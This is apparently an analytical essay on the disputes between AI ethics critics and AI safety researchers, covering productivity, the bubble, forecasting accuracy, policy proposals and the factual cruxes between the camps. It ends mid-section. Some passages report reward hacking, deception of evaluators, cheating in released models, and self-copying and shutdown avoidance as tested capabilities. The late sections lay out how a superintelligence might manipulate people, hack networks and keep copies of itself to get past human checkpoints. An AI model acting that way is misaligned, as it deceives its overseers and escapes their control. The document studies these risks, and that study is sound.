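The publisher's text for Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* describes AI products in health care, education and government as "unreliable, ineffective, unjust and dangerous". Bender told KQED that she sees no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT. Much of her objection is moral and concerns harm to workers and the environment. She also thinks people lose something when they ask a chatbot instead of using an ordinary search engine, where someone with a medical question can compare a hospital's page with a celebrity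 doctor's and might find a forum of people with the same illness. That loss could be real even if the chatbot's answer were perfect. She does accept automatic transcription if somebody checks the result.

Hanna and Bender have made at least one dated forecast, in *WIRED*'s preview of 2026. Bender lists their contribution under a Japanese title that means roughly "Productivity gains from AI will end as an illusion". Many firms' experience fits this forecast so far. Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which about 80 percent reported no measurable effect on jobs or productivity over three years. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that recent American productivity gains look more like firms shedding surplus workers than a benefit from technology. James Landay of Stanford HAI, who isn't one of the critics, also predicted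 that in 2026 more companies would report no gains except in areas such as programming.

Another popular figure is easier to misuse, because a failure rate for projects can be mistaken for one for companies. Hanna told KQED that, according to a report from MIT, 95 percent of companies hadn't really gained value from AI. Storm describes the MIT finding as zero return from 95 percent of pilot projects. A company that ran twenty pilots, each with an independent one in twenty chance of success, would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

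Evidence from individual workers is mixed. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which developers' tasks took 20 percent longer with AI, though the tools are now more than a year old. Platformer cites a survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92 percent of daily AI users said it made them more productive, but suspects that some of this is illusion. Real savings can also disappear. In an example from Fortune (2026), presentations that used to take a week now take a day, but the same team receives five times as many. Making five takes the whole working week again, and somebody then has to read them all.

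Programming is the hardest case for the critics. In the 2024 interview Bender ridiculed Eric Schmidt's suggestion that students tell a language model to clone TikTok, take its users and music, and publish the result. "No, you can't instruct it to do that for you," she said. Models now write large programs on request, so her objection no longer holds for writing the software. It still holds for taking the users, because a social network's value comes from the people on it, and copying the software doesn't bring them along. One of Piper's readers asked where all the new software was if AI is so good at writing it. That is a sensible question about the economy, but a shortage of new products wouldn't show that the programs don't run.

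It is too early to say whether the critics were right about productivity, because most of the surveys cover years when models were much weaker, and 2026 isn't over. Their broader claim that the products are ineffective has proved wrong about mathematics and much programming, but may be right about many of the products that hospitals and schools have bought.

### The bubble

Doctorow called AI a bubble in December 2023, in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* Hanna was more cautious in October 2025. She compared the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres with OpenAI's revenue of perhaps $10 billion a year, and said she didn't know how the story would end. Storm thought in 2025 that the bubble was "about to burst". Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, has joined a discussion of whether the boom rests on real economic fundamentals.

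Share prices fell in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. It stood at 24,187 on 4 December. The index lost 78 percent of its value after the dot-com boom, and the same percentage fall from the October record would take it to about 6,000. It ended 2023 at about 15,000, so it could lose more than a third of its 4 December value and still be higher than when Doctorow wrote.

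Revenue is growing fast at Nvidia, which sells the chips used for AI. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that the company took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter and earned $65.3 billion in profit. But Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' spending on AI, and Hanna asked whether those companies will ever earn it back. The Next Web's October report found that the building boom had left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they brought in. A company can afford that for years if customers eventually pay enough, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

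Investors can lose everything on a technology that works if they pay too much for it, so the AI bubble bursting would not prove that the technology never worked. Critics may still take it as proof, and the LPE Project comes close to doing so when it argues that the coming crisis will result from people overestimating AI. Doctorow points out that the dot-com crash left a good basis for new growth, whereas the cryptocurrency boom left very little that anyone could reuse. A crash would slow the construction of data centres, but existing models would be as capable as before.

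### Safety researchers under the same rule

The extinction statement of May 2023 recommends a priority and makes no prediction. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest safety researchers, forecast that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under the conditions at the time, the most likely result would be the death of everyone on Earth. No one has built such an AI, so his forecast is untested. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, can't be judged yet either, because the decisive events it forecasts take place in 2027.

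Industry forecasts are often easier to check. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* cites Altman's prediction that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" means the prediction can't be strictly false. Read as a firm forecast, it was wrong, because firms' output showed no such change that year.

Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher, made more accurate predictions in part of a July 2022 essay. She argued that if companies trained powerful models by rewarding whatever evaluators approved of, the models would learn to do what earned the reward, and would deceive the evaluators when that was rewarded. The late version of o3 that broke its promises for a supposed reward, and the cheating that several groups have since found in released models, bear out the milder part of her argument. The evidence has not settled whether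 she was right to conclude that this path probably ends with AI taking over.

Two safety researchers gave probabilities for the same event, which makes a more exact score possible. In a February 2022 post Paul Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's estimates of the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard. A common penalty for a forecast of probability p, when the event happens, is

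(1 − p)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Christiano scores 0.85, and Yudkowsky, who said 16 percent, scores 0.71. One event is too little to judge a forecaster by, but both men underestimated the models, as Bender and Koller had on arithmetic.

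## What the critics ask governments to do

Most of the critics' policy demands would make sense whether or not they are right to doubt AI's abilities. In July 2025, just before President Trump published his plan for AI, more than 90 groups launched a rival, the People's AI Action Plan. Public Citizen, a consumer group, describes a coalition of technology, labour, consumer and environmental organisations. Common Dreams lists National Nurses United, a union, and Color of Change, a civil rights group, among the backers. The directors of the AI Now Institute, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, were complaining about control when they said the official plan served AI "that's used on us, not by us".

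### Rules for products already in use

Critics want governments to enforce existing laws. They believe that people and companies cause the harm, so an employer that discriminates is responsible even if it uses software to do it. Suppose a screening program recommends 60 of every 100 men who apply and 42 of every 100 women, which makes the women's rate 70 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80 percent counts as evidence of discrimination, and the employer then has to show that the program picks out people who can do the job. Nobody has to prove intent or look inside the program. In 2025, however, Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

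Consumer law could do something similar for false advertising and unsafe products. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Liability works by changing what a company saves when it is careful. Suppose a precaution costs B and lowers the chance of some harm by p, and the harm would cost L. A company worth W can't pay out more than it has, so the precaution saves it money if

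B < p × (the smaller of L and W).

Most present harms cost far less than the company responsible is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit works well as an incentive to prevent them. A $1 million safeguard that cuts the chance of a $500 million judgment by one percentage point saves an average of $5 million in damages. But a company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Critics can therefore rely on lawsuits much more than safety researchers can.

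Critics also want bans on particular uses. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned most software that claims to read people's emotions at work or school. Some critics support such bans because they think the products can't do what their sellers promise, others because they think working versions would give police and employers too much power. A ban protects even people who never find out that software played a part in their arrest. But it also rules out good uses, such as searching for a kidnapped child.

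The critics also ask for dataset documentation. In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components, that records who collected the data, why, and whom it covers. Models reproduce what is in their training data, and a datasheet could show a buyer that a program for analyzing faces had been trained mostly on images of light-skinned people. Nobody can describe trillions of words in such detail, so "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended collecting no more data than one can document. A company that followed this rule strictly could hardly train a modern chatbot, so requiring it by law would come close to banning them.

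Critics who see corporate power as the root problem make demands about competition and labour. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns in *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* that unaccountable AI will deepen inequality. An antitrust authority could, for instance, bar companies that rent out computing power from owning stakes in AI laboratories, because such an owner has a reason to charge the laboratory's rivals more. Unions want power inside the workplace. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) warns that AI may jeopardise workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination. If employers had a duty to bargain over AI, they would have to negotiate before switching on a new monitoring system, while workers could still change the terms.

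### Data centres and BAAJA

Limits on data centres appeal to critics because they reduce pollution and give local people some leverage over very large companies. Usually a town or county imposes a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits. *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers, According to the AI Industry* (Brown, 2026) counts dozens of moratoria passed around the country in the November elections.

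That month Congress was considering the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on construction permits. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It objects that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over the companies, and speed up construction in exchange for "token ratepayer protections". Ratepayers are the households and firms that pay electricity bills. If a utility spends $500 million on power lines for a data centre and recovers 80 percent from the data centre's owner, splitting the remaining $100 million among a million households costs each one $100.

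Environmentalists quoted in Chow's *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’* (2026) fear that the bill will help companies build gas-powered data centres. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) describes the provisions as "neither all good nor all bad".

AI Now also says voters across the country rejected the AI build-out. The moratoria are good evidence of that in the places that passed them, but congressional elections are weaker evidence because people choose a member of Congress for many reasons. A moratorium may also move construction to the next county, which would protect residents' own water and electricity bills but leave the total amount of computing power the same.

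### Licences, private tests and China

Critics distrust rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A licence that costs $10 million in tests and lawyers would take half the annual income of a firm that earns $20 million, but only 0.01% of the income of one that earns $100 billion. Exempting small developers would remove most of the large firms' advantage, though a firm that outgrew the exemption would suddenly face the full cost.

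They also distrust rules that officials and executives work out together. In 2023 the Senate held nine closed "insight forums" on AI, with company leaders among the guests. Kak and Myers West later called them a "stalling tactic" that had used up the momentum for enforceable law. AI Now, Color of Change and others replied with Friends of the Earth's shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024).

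The critics are also suspicious because officials can use national security to justify speed and secrecy. Kak predicted in 2025 that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the answer would be ["But what about China?"]. In August 2026 her colleague Aya Ibrahim criticised the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. She argued on the AI Now Institute's site that the public can't judge the quality of tests it isn't allowed to see.

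### Amodei's proposals, item by item

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible law for frontier AI (the most capable models). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants companies to slow down. The verdicts in the last column are inferences from what the critics have asked for elsewhere.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | A critic's likely verdict |
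|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess the risks whenever they start to train or internally use a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents | Accept, and extend to other products and harms |
| Outside testing | Submit models to tests by the government or testers it licenses | Rewrite: public testers and published methods |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have | Rewrite: companies neither pay nor choose them |
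| Power to block | Obey orders not to train, use or release a model | Accept, on wider grounds |
| Waiting period | Keep a much stronger model out of AI research for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Rewrite: delay sales as well |
| Industry-wide pacing | Keep to a limit on how fast capabilities advance | Reject if companies set it |

The assessments would cover risks such as misaligned goals and weak security. A critic would welcome the duty to disclose incidents but point out that the law would miss most of the products in the case records. Detroit's face search, the hospital program and the Dutch fraud model were all far less advanced than frontier models. A law could cover them by regulating uses such as policing or benefits, whatever the model's size. Separate laws for the two kinds of risk would address a worry safety researchers might have, that a long list of topics would draw attention away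 from the most dangerous ones.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the tests would look for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Bias and pollution aren't on the list. A regulator would have good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen would be useful to an attacker. But it could publish its methods and pass marks and withhold only the dangerous details, which would answer much of Ibrahim's objection.

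The sharpest criticism of embedded evaluators came after the first version of the plan. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf, who studies political communication and believes that Amodei is sincere, replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that to apply for one eventually. If investors in Anthropic match the salary instead, the evaluator depends on them. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

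The November version would legally require evaluators, and Amodei now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution. That addresses Karpf's point about banks but not his point about pay. A critic might also propose paying evaluators public salaries, funded by a levy on the companies, and barring them from joining a laboratory for two years after they leave. The ban would make recruitment harder, because few people with the right skills would give up so much money.

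Giving governments the power to block a model is closer to what critics want than they might expect. In 2024, AI Now published a study of what AI policy could learn from the American drug regulator, which has to approve a drug before anyone sells it. But that regulator also requires evidence that the drug works, while Amodei's test is whether a model poses an "unacceptable risk to the public", so a useless benefits program would pass. Critics would also worry about the officials who use the power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing for the group behind *AI 2027*, also foresees "many huge problems" with giving officials this power, but still prefers it to letting companies weigh the public's interests against their own.

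The waiting period restricts only research on future models, so a company could sell the new model to hospitals and employers on the first day while its own researchers waited. Someone who cares most about present harms would restrict those sales first.

Safety researchers object that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into a model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment delayed it by 37 days. The waits add up over several generations of AI models, but research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations lie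 ahead, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one.

Critics who deny that anyone can measure general capability would be hard to persuade to support a limit on how fast capabilities advance. Some safety researchers prefer to limit something easier to measure. Lifland's group recommends a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which resembles a limit on data centres. A critic and a safety researcher could vote for the same local moratorium on data centres, but the safety researcher would gain nothing if the company built elsewhere or moved its existing chips from serving customers to research.

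### The subscribers' lawsuit

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publicly agreed with the essay that day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argued that rivals had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what subscribers buy (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

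The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects such lobbying, even by rivals acting together. Private deals between rivals lack that protection, and good intentions may not make them legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove that there was a deal, because several executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything together.

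Critics would agree that a few companies shouldn't decide such a matter in private, but those who think chatbots do more harm than good have little reason to regret slower improvement. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, combined the two camps' language when he said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid most of this dispute. It would also address a question from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who asked in September why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company can slow down alone without permission, but it may lose customers to its rivals, and if it agrees with those rivals to slow down together, it may end up in court.

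### Who says "regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks made a charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had been "orchestrated". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, accuses the companies of wanting to form a cartel.

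The argument from Sacks and his allies sounds much like the hype claim, but they conclude that the government should leave AI mostly alone. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also fears capture but calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed. Noah wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A critic who only warns of capture may therefore help defeat the laws that critics want.

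One way to judge the charge is to ask whom each rule would burden. Karpf says Amodei wants the government to impose testing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its rivals more. The waiting period is a weaker example of capture, because the company with the best model has the most to lose by keeping it out of research. But that company might accept the loss if the rule also made it harder for others to catch up. The charge has to be judged separately for each rule, and a self-serving rule could still be a good one.

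### Shared demands and real conflicts

Both camps can defend state AI laws against Congress. In November 2025 more than 250 organisations opposed a federal ban on such laws, saying it would leave people unable to hold companies accountable (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025)). The teachers' union AFT, Actors' Equity and AI Now signed Demand Progress' *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025). A later letter, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, asks Congress for "a strong federal floor" on which states can build. Amodei similarly says that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, in passages that Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes and endorses.

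The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has also signed the Economic Policy Institute's letter on workers. The Future of Life Institute also has its own declaration, which a supporter quoted by The Verge Today describes as the mission statement of a "key demanding coalition", an alliance of political opponents. Members of such alliances don't have to agree about extinction. Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and well-paid public testers would help with either kind of harm.

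Competition policy is harder to agree on. Critics who want less concentrated power may favor breaking up the largest companies, but that could leave more companies racing to build the same thing. Amodei and Karpf both think commercial rivalry makes the risks worse. China is another source of disagreement. Amodei wants export controls to keep democracies ahead, while Kak sees such arguments as an excuse to ignore everyone else's concerns.

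Open model weights produce the clearest conflict. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the model and change it. Outsiders can use them to repeat safety experiments, and a hospital that has them can keep using a model after its developer raises the price. Critics disagree about how much this helps. Whittaker, Myers West and David Gray Widder argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone doesn't spread power more widely, since a few companies still own the computing resources and data.

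Safety researchers worry that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Its developer can't repair a dangerous fault in every copy, and users can train away its refusals. A law could give independent auditors the right to examine closed weights on a company's own machines, which would help researchers but leave the hospital dependent on the company. It could also allow developers to publish weaker models but not stronger ones. This limit would leave the most capable models with the few companies that critics trust least.

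## Which disagreements with safety researchers are about facts

A disagreement is about facts if accepting the same answer to a factual question would bring the two sides much closer on what to do. Such a question is called a crux. If critics and safety researchers both accepted that no AI system will ever be able to stop people from switching it off, much of the case for limiting computing power would disappear, and so would much of the disagreement over it. Agreeing on the exact number of wrongful arrests that followed false face matches would change little, because few safety researchers doubt that such arrests happen.

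One shared answer may not be enough, because several things have to go wrong before a rogue system causes a catastrophe. Put crudely,

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(harmful aims, given such AI) × P(nobody stops it, given both).

A critic might put these three probabilities at 10, 5 and 10 percent, while a safety researcher might put them at 90, 40 and 60 percent. Multiplied together, they give an overall probability of 0.05 percent for the critic and 21.6 percent for the researcher. If the critic accepted the researcher's figure for capability, the critic's overall probability would rise ninefold but still be only 0.45 percent. Accepting the researcher's figure for aims as well would raise it to 3.6 percent.

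### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) applied a version of this test to almost 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show about science and technology. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled their results. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and evaluations. They also added premises that guests left unstated, since people often take their values for granted.

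The models then compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic, including people who had never met. One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

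Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but the models found seven conflicts between their arguments. Four of these, including the one over which comparison fits, would disappear if the men agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards as they go. That question is therefore a "root" conflict. The other roots are whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

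If conflicts arose at random, each kind of premise would account for about the same share of root conflicts as of premises. The actual shares were different:

| Kind of premise | Extinction: premises | Extinction: root conflicts | AI companions: premises | AI companions: root conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
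| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 10.4% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |

Forecasts and causes made up about two thirds of the root conflicts over extinction. Values and definitions had a larger share in the debate over AI companions, at 40 percent, though claims about causes were still the largest group there. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, cited figures on how many conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's argument doesn't conflict with those figures, because it rests on his preference for human company. This debate was small, so the larger share for values and definitions could be chance.

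Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check the models' later decisions about which arguments conflict. The podcast's mix of guests is a bigger problem. Of 3,215 topic labels, only 50 were for bias and fairness and 18 for environmental harm. The optimists include LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who are closer to the people the ethics critics complain about than to the critics.

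A few guests argued somewhat as the critics do. Eight said the danger comes from people who misuse AI, not from AI acting by itself, and four said the real risk is that AI will amplify problems such as bias, fraud and inequality. Koçak and colleagues class these views as optimistic, but they are optimistic only about extinction. The results are good evidence that people who argue about extinction often disagree about how the world works, but can't show what divides Bender or Gebru from safety researchers.

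### Eight weeks of argument

Long discussion might bring people who disagree about facts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to do this. In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

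| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either.

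The groups already agreed on one important question, whether AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 percent and the median worried participant at 88 percent. Despite this shared answer, their final estimates of the chance of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 160. They disagreed about what would come after. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

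The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they could expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That sounds useless, but an average can hide a large change. In one of the institute's illustrations, a person at 25 percent would drop to 6.2 percent after some piece of good news but thinks it only 20 percent likely, and would otherwise rise to 29.7 percent:

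0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

The expected change is zero, although the news itself would cut the estimate by three quarters.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. They don't represent the ethics critics well, because Bender would probably reject the question about outperforming people, and the sceptics did not think the danger was imaginary. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The worried participants were unusual too, because effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended them.

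Past accuracy doesn't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored an earlier contest with 169 participants on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Stubbornness isn't unique to AI debates either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, only about a third reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

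### How far capability will grow

How capable AI will become is the most important crux for the ethics critics, though not for the forecasters. Someone who thinks machines will never do most of what people can do has little reason to ask what aims machines that capable would have. Safety researchers think AI may come to far exceed people, perhaps quickly, once it can do AI research.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, restates the critics' doubts as testable claims. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi replies that nobody has seen one in sixty years, and that humans devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. For most of those sixty years, however, no computer could do any AI research, so the lack of an explosion then is weak evidence against a future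 one. The more recent record is better evidence. He reports that self-improvement experiments brought modest gains over one or two rounds and then levelled off, but his evidence ends in November 2025.

El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns is weaker. He notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But a model that scores 90 percent can gain at most 10 points. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, scores have risen steeply since early 2025. He also calls current models "narrow", which no longer fits systems that both write software and prove famous conjectures.

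### Whether systems will pursue unwanted aims

Even if both sides agreed that AI will become extremely capable, they could still disagree about whether it would want anything. The critics deny that language models have aims. LeCun is unworried for a different reason. He argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social species and that engineers have no incentive to build it into machines. Safety researchers answer that engineers wouldn't have to build it in, because staying switched on and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

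El Louadi argues that today's models tell users what they want to hear, which looks more like excessive deference than a bid for power. That is a fair description of many chatbots. But training that rewards a system for pleasing whoever scores its work also rewards deceiving the scorer when deception scores better, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 found that this kind of behaviour grew during training. The experiments didn't show whether such habits would become broad, lasting aims.

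El Louadi also writes that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but cites no measurements. A well-documented fall would be important evidence, provided the models hadn't simply learned to recognise tests.

Evidence that AI systems have stable, unwanted aims would change some critics' conclusions much more than others'. It would undermine Bender and Hanna's case for calling the rogue machine a fantasy, but a critic who objects mainly to companies' power could accept it and treat it as one more reason to restrain those companies.

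### Whether checkpoints would stop a catastrophe

Critics have a third argument that doesn't depend on the other two. In the 2023 Noema essay, four AI researchers, including a Google vice president, assume for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, but deny that it could easily kill everyone. They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, it can't hunt, and its effect on the climate depends on what people build.

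A superintelligence would try to keep humans alive because it would see that it needed them, much as humans need plants for oxygen. To do without people, it would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. People could stop at any step towards such an economy, and they could also refuse to give AI control of weapons.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after a superintelligence exists. They think the later ones would fail because such a system could make money by trading, manipulate or impersonate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. Eric Schmidt asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, but this argument suggests that the system would have prepared for that. The earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build it, is more promising, but it requires people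 to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

The reply is persuasive partly because of how superintelligence is defined. If a system is better than people at planning, persuasion and nearly everything else, it will naturally find ways round their precautions. But even with trading profits and stolen passwords, it would need people to mine copper. This physical dependence would at least slow it down, and the reply includes little about how it would overcome this.

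The Noema argument has a more serious gap, because an AI system's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts. Companies are automating factories and warehouses because it is profitable, and a system could cooperate until they had finished. The essay predicted that robotics would lag far behind software, but that would only delay the danger. The argument also assumes that the system wants to survive and understands what it needs. A person who used AI to design a pathogen, or a system that pursued some goal recklessly, might kill people without caring whether the power stations kept running.

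Natural history doesn't settle the matter. The worried forecasters started from the large mammals that disappeared on most continents after humans arrived. In response, the essay cites the Late Devonian period, when spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is a good reply to the view that intelligence decides which species survive, but it also shows that something can cause a mass extinction without hostility, or any aims at all.

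Having many checkpoints sounds reassuring, but it matters more whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and people have a 70 percent chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, all five fail with probability

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024,

or about a quarter of one percent. Now add a 10 percent chance that a race between companies or countries makes everyone ignore all five. The total rises to just over 10 percent.

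Critics of corporate power should be especially wary of this argument, because it relies on companies and governments to notice a danger and give up something valuable. The cases these critics have documented give reason to doubt that this will happen. For example, officials ignored legal warnings about Robodebt. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The heads of the leading laboratories asked for a slowdown, but Anthropic's own experimental wait lasts only 14 days.

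### Whether work done now helps

Money spent on a real danger may be poorly spent if nobody can do anything about it yet. The Noema essay says that the unknowns grow so fast the further ahead one looks that planning for a far-off superintelligence is impractical, and that guessing how it might manipulate people yields no concrete precautions. El Louadi thinks nobody can design rules for an entity that doesn't exist. Safety researchers reply that engineers usually learn from failures, but that the first serious failure here might leave no chance to learn from it. Both sides accept some of the same work. The essay supports research on detecting manipulative behaviour, for example, because it would be useful now.

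The essay also compares AI with asteroids, on which governments spend fairly little because a large impact is unlikely. But astronomers know it is unlikely partly because NASA spent years finding and tracking the largest asteroids near Earth. Research into a remote danger can be worthwhile even if it mostly shows that people can stop worrying.

Swoboda and colleagues examine another reason for doing less, which they call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, greed or malice, and there are already good reasons to guard against those, so nobody needs to study machine takeovers. They agree that better regulation of ordinary failings would reduce many risks. But someone may have to study the extreme cases to know which failings matter most. For example, a rule against careless testing isn't much help until someone has worked out how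 to test a deceptive system carefully.

Agreeing on the facts could even widen this dispute. Suppose both sides accepted that nothing learned from today's models will apply to much more powerful ones. A critic would conclude that the money should go to reducing present harms, especially if attention is scarce, while many safety researchers would conclude that companies must stop building more powerful models.

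### What would change their minds

These observations would be reasonable grounds for each side to move, though not proof that the other was right:

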